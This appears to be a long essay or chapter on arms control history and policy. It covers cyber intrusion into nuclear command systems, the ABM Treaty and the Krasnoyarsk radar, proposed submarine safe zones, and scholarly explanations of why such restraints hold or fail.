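James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argues that hacking nuclear systems could cause a war that nobody intended. His main concern in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) is that a target may be unable to tell espionage from sabotage. An intruder has to find a flaw in a network to copy its data, and might later use the same flaw to install software that shuts the network down. Even if the target proves that the malware it has found can only copy files, it remains exposed until it finds and fixes the flaw, which it may not have time to do during a crisis.

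The incidents-at-sea agreement could separate spying from threatening behaviour by requiring surveillance ships to stay at a distance, which an intruder inside a computer network cannot do in the same way.

Successful espionage is threatening in itself. A missile crew doesn't normally learn whether the netting over its launcher has hidden it, but a government that finds an intruder in its command network knows that at least one defence has failed. It may fear that the intruder has copied the launchers' positions and will strike before they can move. Acton notes that hacking could allow continuous monitoring of the enemy's forces, which no practical number of high-resolution satellites could provide. An attacker with that access would have much less need for AI that searches satellite images.

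The danger increases when a network supports both nuclear and conventional operations, as some American communications and early-warning systems do. In a conventional war, Russia might break into such a system to learn about ordinary missile defences, and American officers might think it was preparing to weaken those defences before a nuclear attack. Acton notes that American policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

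Malware can also spread beyond its target. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack, which the United States and its allies blamed on Russia, also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. If malware accidentally spread to a nuclear network, the state that owned it might reasonably assume that its enemy had put the malware there deliberately.

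These are plausible ways for a crisis to escalate, but there is no public case of a cyber intrusion bringing two countries close to nuclear war. Acton's nearest example is much milder. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, then at the White House, recalled that officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers, some of them American.

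### Proposals to keep intruders out of NC3

Acton suggests that states could agree not to launch any cyber operation against each other's nuclear forces or NC3. A joint American and Chinese study by Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, considers how two rivals might write such a promise for the most important, or "core", parts of these systems. It describes three versions:

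- The two countries agree on a general description of core systems, such as command posts and early-warning satellites, and stay out of all of them.
- Each country gives the other a list of particular systems that are off limits. It accepts that the other might accidentally enter a system it has left off the list.
- Neither country provides a list, but each takes great care. If one finds an intruder it believes came from the other, it reports the intrusion, and the other is expected to withdraw or offer a reassuring explanation.

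The third version closely resembles the 1989 procedure of notifying and stopping. It avoids identifying the most valuable networks to the enemy in advance, but the intruder still learns from each complaint that a particular system matters and that the target detected the intrusion. A Soviet captain who complained about jamming revealed much less, because both crews already knew where the other ship was.

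Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas, while American experts mostly considered them unwise or impractical. The Americans did not trust China to keep such a promise and assumed China would start any war. They therefore wanted the United States to keep the ability to disrupt Chinese missiles, including conventional ones that share command systems with nuclear forces. The Chinese participants had less to give up, since they doubted China could attack American NC3 as effectively.

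### Can such a promise work?

If spying and sabotage look alike, an inspector may never be able to show which one an intruder intended. This is a stronger argument against banning only sabotage than against banning all intrusion, because under the wider ban entering the network is a breach whatever the intruder's purpose.

The wider ban still has to specify which networks it covers. The 1989 agreement protected command networks of every kind, but a permanent ban on hacking any military network would be far too broad for either country to accept. A ban limited to purely nuclear networks would leave out dual-use systems, where Acton thinks misunderstandings are especially likely.

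Identifying violators is a more serious problem. Hackers can route an attack through other countries or imitate another group's methods. Perkovich and colleagues mention Russian hackers who took over Iranian hacking tools and used them in at least 35 countries. The attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues pointing to North Korea.

Acton argues that a promise could be enforceable without being verifiable in the usual way, because a state tempted to break it would have to expect that the target might find the intrusion and respond in kind. The threat of retaliation would probably deter some operations, but carrying it out would mean breaking into the other side's nuclear networks, which would be especially dangerous if the victim had blamed the wrong country. The Carnegie and Shanghai researchers have a safer idea, which is that a suspected country could help find the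 real culprit. This would be useful after an accident or a third party's attack, though a guilty government would gain time by pretending to cooperate.

The hardest objection to a ban on intrusion is that governments want access to enemy NC3. Intelligence from inside these networks could give early notice of a nuclear attack, and it might also calm a crisis by showing that the enemy was not preparing to attack. Satellites and intercepted signals can provide only part of this information. Governments would give up less under a ban that applied only in peacetime, but intruders often need to enter a network in peacetime to be ready for war. Even a peacetime ban would therefore be a serious loss for an agency that has spent years getting in.

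Non-interference with satellites lasted because both superpowers depended on their own satellites and each could expect to notice interference. A promise not to enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks would start without either condition. In cyberspace, the state that is better at intrusion may believe it gains more from access to its rival's networks than it loses from intrusions into its own, and successful espionage goes unnoticed.

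Some evidence suggests that states can restrain cyber operations. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal business secrets for commercial advantage. A US counterintelligence agency judged in 2018 that Chinese activity was lower than before the agreement, and Acton takes this to mean that China had largely stopped stealing for commercial gain. But the security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese intrusions began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement may have reinforced a decline that was already under way. A military also loses less by giving up commercial theft than by giving up cyber access to enemy missiles.

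Acton proposes a less demanding step, in which each state would assure the others that only its head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against another country's nuclear forces or NC3, including dual-use networks. Perkovich and colleagues also recommend approval by senior leaders. States would not have to disclose secret networks, and a leader might refuse an operation that an intelligence agency considered routine. However, outsiders could not check whether the rule was working, and a leader could still make a bad decision.

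States can also reduce what an intruder could find. Acton suggests that militaries could stop tracking their own mobile missiles after the missiles leave their bases. When an American missile submarine is on patrol, nobody outside its crew knows where it is, so a hacker cannot steal its position from headquarters. Commanders of land-based missiles would lose some control, which might matter if they needed to cancel an order.

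Another proposal in the Carnegie and Shanghai study would put important strategic satellites off limits, perhaps to every kind of attack. This would avoid drawing a boundary around the rest of NC3 and give the United States and China a version of the promise that Washington had with Moscow. In *A New Era*, Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy, also sees an opportunity for the two countries to discuss interference with sensitive satellites. Such a rule would be difficult because American missile-warning satellites can detect conventional missile launches as well as nuclear ones. In a war over Taiwan, China would have an ordinary military reason to blind them, as would the United States to want them protected.

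## Protecting the ability to retaliate: the ABM Treaty and submarine safe zones

An attacker that cannot destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles or cut off their commanders may still hope to shoot down the missiles fired in return. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, barred the two superpowers from building defences large enough to do that. It restricted a technology by its intended target, allowing each side unlimited missiles for shooting down bombers but very few for shooting down intercontinental missiles. Cold War analysts also proposed protecting missile submarines by designating seas that anti-submarine forces would have to avoid, but Washington and Moscow never agreed on any.

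### A technology defined by its target

In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a possible way of saving their own cities. They did so because a country facing a large missile defence can build more missiles to restore its ability to retaliate, and its rival then needs more interceptors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), many officials believed that neither side would limit its missiles while the other could build widespread defences. The two governments therefore paired the treaty with a temporary freeze on missile launchers.

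The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and says such systems "currently" consist of interceptors, launchers and radars. The definition is based on what a system does, so a laser that destroyed warheads would also count. But the two sides agreed to discuss specific limits if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which was researching a partly space-based missile shield, took this to mean that it could develop and test such systems until the two sides agreed on limits. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, credits the US Senate more than Soviet protests with defeating that interpretation. Senators did not want a president to reinterpret a treaty they had approved.

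The treaty allowed each country two small defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Defending silos fit the treaty's purpose because it protected missiles that a state would use to retaliate. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per country. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow. The United States built its site among the silos of North Dakota and closed it in 1976.

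Air defence was harder to separate from missile defence because the Soviet Union had a huge network of anti-aircraft missiles, and improved versions might have been able to hit incoming warheads. Article VI therefore barred each side from giving any non-ABM missile, launcher or radar the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode".

### What counted as a test

Satellite photographs of an anti-aircraft missile cannot show whether it could hit a warhead. Tests are easier to observe, because the target and the interceptor fly high above a known range. An army is also unlikely to rely on an untested interceptor to defend its capital. The ban on testing therefore let each side partly check whether the other was obeying the ban on giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to hit warheads.

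The United States set out its own understanding of "tested in an ABM mode" in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor would count if a crew fired it at a target that flew like a strategic missile, or sent it higher than any aircraft could fly. The Pentagon's research director also told the Senate that, as a rough threshold, tests against targets faster than 2 km/s or at altitudes above 40 km would need a closer look.

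The two governments agreed on a joint definition of testing in the *Agreed Statement* (1978) of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body they had created to handle complaints. An ABM interceptor counted as tested if an ABM radar guided it against a strategic missile, even if it missed. A radar counted as tested if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, but not if a missile merely crossed its field of view while the radar was doing another job. Both sides also promised not to test air defences and missile defences at the same time on the same range, because an air-defence crew could otherwise use a missile-defence test as cover to practise on warheads.

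Once a type of radar had met the definition, the treaty restricted every radar of that type. In the 1980s the Soviet Union moved two such radars from its test range in Kazakhstan to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. American officials who visited in December 1987 found that the equipment was not working, but the United States still called this an illegal deployment, as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* records. The same document lists the SA-12, a Soviet air-defence missile that might have been able to hit strategic missiles, only as a concern. Without a test that met the definition, the Americans had much less evidence of a violation.

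### The speed limits of 1997

The treaty never defined a strategic missile. In 1972 the two sides counted land-based missiles as strategic if they had a range of at least 5,500 km. They also counted some submarine missiles with much shorter ranges, such as the Soviet SS-N-5, which could fly only 1,400 km, because a submarine can approach the coast before firing.

This became a problem after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 and the United States stepped up work on theatre missile defences, which are meant for regional wars. China already had a missile with a range of 3,500 km. If a range of 1,400 km made a missile strategic, a defence against the Chinese missile would count as an ABM system. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing THAAD, the US Army's new interceptor, would break the treaty as officials then understood it.

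Speed offered a better dividing line, because a ballistic missile must fly faster to go farther. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will carry a warhead a given distance is

*v* = 7.9 km/s × √(2*s* / (1 + *s*)),

where *s* is the sine of half the angle between the launch point and the target, measured at the centre of the Earth.

| Range | Speed needed | Example |
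| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | Soviet SS-N-5 |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | Chinese CSS-2 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | Shortest-range land-based missile counted in 1972 |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | Typical intercontinental missile |

Real missiles need slightly less speed than this because their engines burn out well above the ground. A limit of about 5 km/s therefore falls between the speed of the Chinese missile and the speeds of the intercontinental ones.

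In November 1993 the United States proposed that a defence should count as an ABM system only if it had been tested against a target faster than 5 km/s. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to hit strategic missiles without such a test, and wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 km/s. A faster interceptor lets one battery defend a larger area. In 100 seconds an interceptor at 3 km/s travels 300 km, while one at 4.5 km/s travels 450 km and can reach an area 2.25 times as large. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s, but the US Navy was considering designs of 4 to 4.8 km/s, which the United States refused to give up.

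The compromise came on 26 September 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a theatre defence was lawful if its tests stayed within three limits:

- The interceptor flew no faster than 3 km/s.
- The target missile flew no faster than 5 km/s.
- The target missile's range was no more than 3,500 km.

For faster interceptors, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) set the same limits on targets and banned interceptors based in space. Beyond that, each country would judge for itself whether a fast interceptor complied with the treaty. Podvig concludes that the deal left the most serious dispute unresolved, since Russia worried most about fast interceptors and the space-based sensors that might guide them. He also thinks negotiating weakened Russia's position. When the United States declared THAAD lawful in January 1995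 and tested it that April, Russia could not easily file a formal complaint about a question it was still discussing.

The 1997 statements never entered into force. They depended on a separate memorandum that named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Russia approved the package in 2000, but the Clinton administration never sent the memorandum to the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. Some members of Congress wanted the treaty to lapse for lack of a partner, so a technical settlement that both governments had accepted failed partly because of a dispute over which states had inherited the treaty.

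### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A large radar that warns of a missile attack may also be able to guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the negotiators expected them to be the earliest sign that a country was cheating by building a national defence. The treaty permitted new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would be poorly placed to track warheads to targets inland.

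The two sides also limited other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A radar's average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. A radar with an average power of 10 kilowatts and a 300-square-metre antenna would reach that limit. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work had begun several years earlier, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay in finding it to cloud and the long northern nights. The radar stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across about 4,600 km of Soviet territory. By contrast, the CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* had judged another large Soviet radar lawful because it was on the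 country's periphery and faced outward.

Moscow said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. The Americans answered that its antenna pointed towards the horizon, which suits a radar looking for missiles better than one following objects high overhead. They also suggested that it might direct interceptors, but specialists quoted in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press report in the CIA's files, saw no evidence of that. In 1988 American negotiators were told to argue that features visible from space gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for warning or for missile defence. The siting rule made that distinction unnecessary, because an inland radar of either kind was illegal. But the exemption for space tracking gave Moscow an excuse that photographs alone could not disprove.

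By 1987 the evidence was available outside intelligence agencies. The physicist Peter Zimmerman recounts in *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* that a Swedish company released a commercial satellite photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and that three American congressmen later toured the site for almost four hours. Soviet officials complained about a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, which was outside US territory. The United States refused to trade one radar for the other. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it said that no new treaty on strategic weapons was possible until the Krasnoyarsk radar was taken down.

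In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded to the US secretary of state that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning and that his country had built it inland to save money. Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", and demolition had begun by May 1990.

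Satellites revealed the breach, but the Soviet Union took nearly seven years to begin correcting it. It acted when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons and the radar was an obstacle to it. A Soviet leader who needed a treaty less might have finished the radar and kept to the cover story.

### The American withdrawal

Article XV allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002.

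American critics of the treaty argued that it left the United States defenceless against even a few missiles from North Korea. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, say such treaties had the advantage that only two countries had to agree. But a treaty between two countries could not limit a third country's missiles, and an American defence against North Korea's would have been far too small to stop Russia's. Before withdrawing, the United States tried to amend the treaty to permit such a defence, but Russia refused.

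Supporters of the treaty replied that a small defence might grow. The radars and satellites that serve a few dozen interceptors could later serve hundreds, and Russia would have to plan for that long before it happened. The treaty's supporters therefore expected Russia to stop reducing its arsenal.

Later events partly support each side. Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty on deep cuts in strategic weapons, as soon as the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. But the two countries had signed another reduction treaty only weeks earlier, and they agreed on further cuts in 2010, so the feared arms race did not come quickly. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as an answer to American missile defences, though he may have wanted some of them anyway.

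The United States later installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. That was fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site, but they defended the whole country, which the treaty's central rule had banned. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield with interceptors in orbit, so the supporters' prediction about size looks more accurate now than it did in 2010.

### Seas closed to submarine hunters

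Missile defences can intercept retaliatory missiles after launch, while anti-submarine forces can destroy the submarines carrying them before launch. By the late 1970s, Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy kept many of these submarines in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, with attack submarines and aircraft to protect them. Western officers called these protected areas bastions.

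*Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018), from the Simons Foundation, a Canadian disarmament charity, describes the concern behind proposals for safe zones. American and Soviet attack submarines were following each other's missile submarines, and strategists, peace researchers and some military planners feared that a collision or misjudgement might escalate. Americans raised the idea of safe zones at unofficial meetings with Soviet delegations, former President Jimmy Carter backed it, and Gorbachev included a similar proposal in a 1987 speech at Murmansk.

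In the simplest version of a submarine safe zone, each country would name a patrol area and the other would keep its anti-submarine forces out. A more elaborate plan from ACDIS, an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, would let conventionally armed warships enter but bar them from tracking the owner's missile submarines. Internationally monitored picket lines around the zone would give other countries some confidence that nuclear-armed submarines were not secretly entering or leaving.

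Gathering submarines in a known area makes them easier to find if the other side breaks its promise, though a large zone would still offer a lot of cover. The Barents Sea covers about 1.4 million square km. A hunter that could hear a quiet submarine 10 km away could listen to about 314 square km at a time, less than 1/4,000 of the sea.

The zones would have benefited the Soviet Union more than the United States. American missile submarines patrolled the open ocean, where the Soviet navy had great difficulty finding them. The United States would have given up access to Soviet bastions in return for protection its submarines hardly needed.

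### Why the US Navy refused

A submarine safe zone would have ruled out part of the US Navy's plan for war with the Soviet Union. The Navy's Maritime Strategy, which Admiral James Watkins published in January 1986, called for American attack submarines to move into Soviet home waters at the start of a war and sink Soviet submarines there, including those carrying nuclear missiles. Watkins expected these losses to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour while the fighting was still conventional, giving Moscow a reason to end the war.

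The plan also had a purely conventional purpose. Stefanick (1986) explains that a threat to the missile submarines could force Soviet attack submarines onto the defensive. Those guarding the bastions could not be in the Atlantic sinking ships that carried American troops and supplies to Europe. An essay for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) claimed that American submarines could enter the bastions "at will".

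Some opponents of the zones rejected their purpose. A writer for the Naval Submarine League, an association of American submariners and their supporters, complained that the zones would mean a return to deterrence by mutual destruction. He wanted a president to have the option of fighting a nuclear war by attacking the enemy's missile submarines.

Linton Brooks, a former submarine commander and arms control ambassador, later argued more carefully that limits on submarine operations near Russia would not increase stability, because no prudent planner could assume that the US Navy would find all or even most of Russia's missile submarines. Missile silos are different, since an attacker could strike them all at once.

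Brooks's argument makes the other writer's hopes look unrealistic, because a navy that can find only a few missile submarines cannot do much to win a nuclear war by sinking them. The argument is less convincing on the plan to tie down Soviet attack submarines, which worked only if Moscow feared for its missile submarines. A frightened government might have used nuclear weapons before it lost more of those submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) suggests that American public statements may have encouraged the Soviet belief that Western forces would attack them.

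### The same sensors find both kinds of submarine

Even a navy with no wish to threaten missile submarines has to hunt attack submarines, which can sink its ships. The sonar, aircraft and seabed microphones it uses to find them can also find missile submarines. A clear recording of a submarine's machinery may reveal its class, but a faint one may show only that a submarine is there. In a war, a captain who fears a torpedo will probably attack without waiting to identify the submarine.

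Submariners did not always separate the two tasks, even in their terminology. "Strategic ASW" (anti-submarine warfare) normally means hunting missile submarines, but the Naval Submarine League's *Strategic ASW* argued that the term should mean a campaign against the enemy's whole submarine force.

The ABM Treaty could deal with a similar overlap by regulating tests, because an intercontinental missile flies much faster than an aircraft or a battlefield missile. Missile and attack submarines can't be separated this way, because their speeds and depths overlap. A crew that practises on its own side's attack submarines learns most of what it needs to find an enemy's missile submarines. AI that picks out faint submarine noises would also be useful against both types.

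A safe zone avoids this problem by restricting where a navy can hunt submarines of any type. But attack submarines could shelter in the zone between raids. Low-frequency sound can also travel hundreds of kilometres, so microphones outside the zone might pick up submarines inside it.

Compliance would be much harder to check than at Krasnoyarsk because submarines are built to avoid detection. The zone's owner would have to find an intruder with its own anti-submarine forces, and a complaint would reveal to the other side how well those forces could detect its submarines. Submarines can lose track of each other even at close range. In March 1993, the American attack submarine *Grayling* collided with the Russian missile submarine *Novomoskovsk* while following it in the Barents Sea.

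### Proposals for encounters under water today

The Simons Foundation wants to revive submarine safe zones in the Arctic. It argues that the United States and Russia have avoided threatening each other's missile submarines for most of the time since the Cold War, so an agreement would partly confirm existing behaviour. It also cites a 2009 paper by Russian and American academics proposing that Russia keep its northern missile submarines in the Barents Sea and the United States keep its attack submarines out. NATO would probably object that the zone would also give refuge to Russia's northern attack submarines, which sail from the same coast and in some cases carry long-range cruise missiles.

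Su and colleagues think states are unlikely to give up useful military AI altogether. They instead suggest rules for provocative activities, modelled on the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. One activity they have in mind is a test of AI algorithms by Australia, Britain and the United States in December 2023. That month, the three countries had announced that AI would help their patrol aircraft process data from sonobuoys, floating microphones that listen for submarines.

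The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would need changes to work under water. It relies on captains who can see each other and exchange signals, but a submarine commander who answers a signal gives away his position. A promise not to follow missile submarines in peacetime, along with a private channel for reporting collisions, would suit submarines better, though neither side could be sure that the other was keeping the promise.

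A country can also respond without any agreement. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that recommends road-mobile missiles in case AI and better sensors make American submarines easier to find. In 1986 the US Navy expected to do most of the submarine hunting. If the Navy comes to fear for its own missile submarines, the United States will have a new reason to want limits. But those submarines patrol too much of the ocean for a closed zone to protect them, so the United States would need a rule against tracking them anywhere.

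## Why some of these rules held and others failed

The ABM Treaty restrained rival superpowers for 30 years, while the 1936 submarine rule broke down within weeks of the start of World War II. Scholars attribute such differences to how useful the forbidden act is, how safely each side can verify the other's compliance, and how much each fears retaliation. The table compares the cases, including two rules that states discussed but never adopted.

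| Rule | What it protects | Motive | How it defines the category | Exceptions | Who checks | Parties | Record in war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine rule, 1936 | Merchant ships and people aboard | Humanitarian; also suited Britain | Type of ship, left undefined | Ships that refuse to stop or resist search | Nobody | 53 states | Broke down within weeks |
| Incendiary protocol, 1980 | Civilians | Humanitarian | Weapon's main design purpose, and the place | Some ground-launched attacks | Outside groups | Many states; not Israel or Syria | Mixed |
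| Hague rules, 1954 and 1999 | Cultural sites | Heritage | Importance; lists for the strongest protection | Military necessity | UNESCO, after damage | Many states; Russia, Israel and the US outside the 1999 rules | Mixed, with heavy damage |
| Article 56, 1977 | Dams, dykes, nuclear power stations | Humanitarian | Three types of installation | Direct support for military operations | IAEA at some nuclear sites | 174 states; not the US, Israel or Iran | No major radiation release, but fighting around reactors |
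| India–Pakistan ban, 1988 | Nuclear installations | Strategic | Broad list of types | None | Yearly lists that nobody verifies | Two | No confirmed attack |
| Worldwide ban, 1980s talks | Nuclear facilities | Mixed | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement | None | Attacks continued |
| Non-interference, 1972–2026 | Satellites and sensors for verification | Strategic | Function, left vague on purpose | None | Each owner | US and Soviet Union, then Russia | No war between them |
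| Command networks, 1989 | Military communications | Strategic | Function | Applies only in peacetime, near the other side's forces | Crews and a joint commission | US and Soviet Union, then Russia | Does not apply |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Ability to retaliate | Strategic | What a system can hit, judged partly by tests | Two small sites, later one | Satellites and a joint commission | US and Soviet Union, then Russia | One major breach; no war between them |
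| Submarine safe zones | Missile submarines | Strategic | Area of sea | No agreement | The zone's owner | None | Never adopted |

### Military value, horror and clarity

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) separates whether states want a limit from whether they can keep one. States want a limit more if the weapon seems horrible, for example because it causes cruel wounds, kills indiscriminately or threatens political stability. They want it less if the weapon is useful, and usefulness generally matters more. A limit is easier to keep if the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it in practice, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states need to agree.

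In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but never used it against each other in battle. They also began the war trying to spare each other's cities, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers lost their way on 24 August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany launched the Blitz.

Scharre and Lamberth borrow an explanation from the economist Thomas Schelling. "No gas" was a line both sides could recognise without discussing it, and leaders could keep the gas in storage under central control. Keeping to "military targets only" depended on bomber crews whose bombs often missed. But governments knew by 1939 that gas was unlikely to win battles, while air forces expected a great deal from bombing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to clarity.

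This explanation fits most of the table. The submarine rule required navies to give up a very valuable method of attack, and following it put submarines in danger. Scharre and Lamberth rate the incendiary protocol a mixed success, as one would expect of a complicated rule about a weapon with good substitutes. The India–Pakistan ban has two parties and no exceptions, and it protects sites that neither country has much military reason to bomb. A worldwide ban needed far more governments to agree, and some of them wanted to keep the option of bombing a rival's nuclear programme.

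The satellite promise is harder to explain this way, because the superpowers deliberately left its coverage vague and it still lasted for decades. The ABM Treaty also restrained both sides, though it never defined a strategic missile. Scharre and Lamberth allow for complicated rules between two parties in peacetime, which covers both cases. Vagueness probably does most harm when a soldier has to decide in combat whether a target is protected. In peacetime, a government unsure whether a satellite is protected has time to think and good reason to leave it alone.

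A bigger weakness is that six factors can explain almost any outcome in ten cases. Military value is also much easier to judge afterwards. The Hague conference of 1899 voted down a Russian proposal to ban submarines, which many delegates thought would be useful only for coastal defence.

### When inspection endangers the inspected side

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons when doing so could often save money without changing the balance of power. They argue that the main obstacle is inspection, which has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspecting side could use the information to win a war. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

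A simplified version of their model shows how much checking a deal needs. Suppose that building a forbidden weapon costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding in a given period, which would bring a gain of *G*. The other side detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*, and a successful one soon becomes obvious. If the deal can be worth at most *S* to the possible cheat, compliance is possible when

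[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If *S* = 20, *G* = 100, *k* = 2 and cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspectors must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, they must detect at least seven in eight. Cheating is more likely to succeed when a state can build the weapon quickly, so such weapons need more intrusive inspection, which exposes more of the state's other secrets.

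Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks were. In Iraq in the 1990s, the security office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. He obstructed inspectors even after suspending the programmes, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

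The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better inspection methods can help. American negotiators first wanted inspections anywhere at any time, but neither side would expose that many secrets. They settled for access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The same trade-off helps explain the ABM Treaty, because each side could watch large radars and missile tests from space. The trade-off would also have made submarine safe zones hard to police. India and Pakistan reduce the problem by giving each other only approximate coordinates for their nuclear facilities.

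But Coe and Vaynman explain limits on building weapons, which a state can do in secret. A torpedoed ship or a burning cathedral is hard to hide, even if it is unclear who attacked it or what they intended. Germany openly declared a zone in which it would sink ships on sight, so a lack of inspectors does not explain why the submarine rule failed.

### Fear of retaliation

When violations are easy to see, the victim can respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow found that when two countries had both ratified a treaty, they were more likely to show restraint, but also more likely to copy each other's violations once restraint failed.

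Several cases in the table fit the idea that rules hold when each side can retaliate in kind. Both superpowers had satellites to lose, and India and Pakistan both have reactors. By contrast, Ukraine had no missile-warning radars for Russia to attack in return, and Iran could not bomb reactors in the United States. But retaliation does not explain America's submarine campaign against Japan. American planners had discussed it before the war, so they were not responding to a Japanese violation.

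Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, also found that compliance is lower where individuals have more opportunity to break the rules. The Soviet government spent years building the Krasnoyarsk radar that violated the ABM Treaty. A single submarine commander broke the 1936 rule on the first day of Britain's war, apparently by mistake, and any gun crew can shell a church. An air strike on an Indian or Pakistani reactor would probably need approval from national leaders. How easily individuals can break a rule explains the outcomes in the table at least as well as how clear the rule is.

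### Rules against things nobody wanted to do

A long record of compliance may mean only that a rule requires very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states often comply with treaties because they wrote them to require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raises the related problem that the states that join may be the ones that already intended to comply.

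Statistical studies have not settled whether even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has nearly 200 parties, limits proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies that tested whether membership is associated with less proliferation, with varying results. Ten very different cases are too few for that kind of analysis. Evidence that a state gave up something it wanted in order to keep a rule would be more useful.

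The ABM Treaty provides that evidence, though mostly from its later years. Missile defences were poor in the 1970s, so the two sides sacrificed little by obeying the treaty. Later, the Reagan administration had to abandon its looser reading of the treaty, and the Soviet Union had to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States finally withdrew because it wanted a defence that the treaty prohibited.

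The objection also does not apply to the submarine rule, which clearly banned something navies wanted to do. But the rule's failure does not prove that it was badly drafted. Its drafters were trying to restrain a weapon that had already sunk an enormous amount of shipping, and they would have had more success with an easier problem.

Reservations are another sign that a rule restricts what states would otherwise do, because a government rarely reserves a right it has no interest in using. The American reservation to the incendiary protocol suggests that the protocol's ban on air attacks was a real restriction, and the British and French reservations to Article 56 suggest the same about that rule. But these reservations also weakened the rules for some of the states that would have had to change their plans.

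The objection applies to the India–Pakistan ban and the satellite promise, because no government is known to have given up anything important to keep them. For the same reason, NATO's care around Roman ruins in Libya is weak evidence that the Hague rules work.

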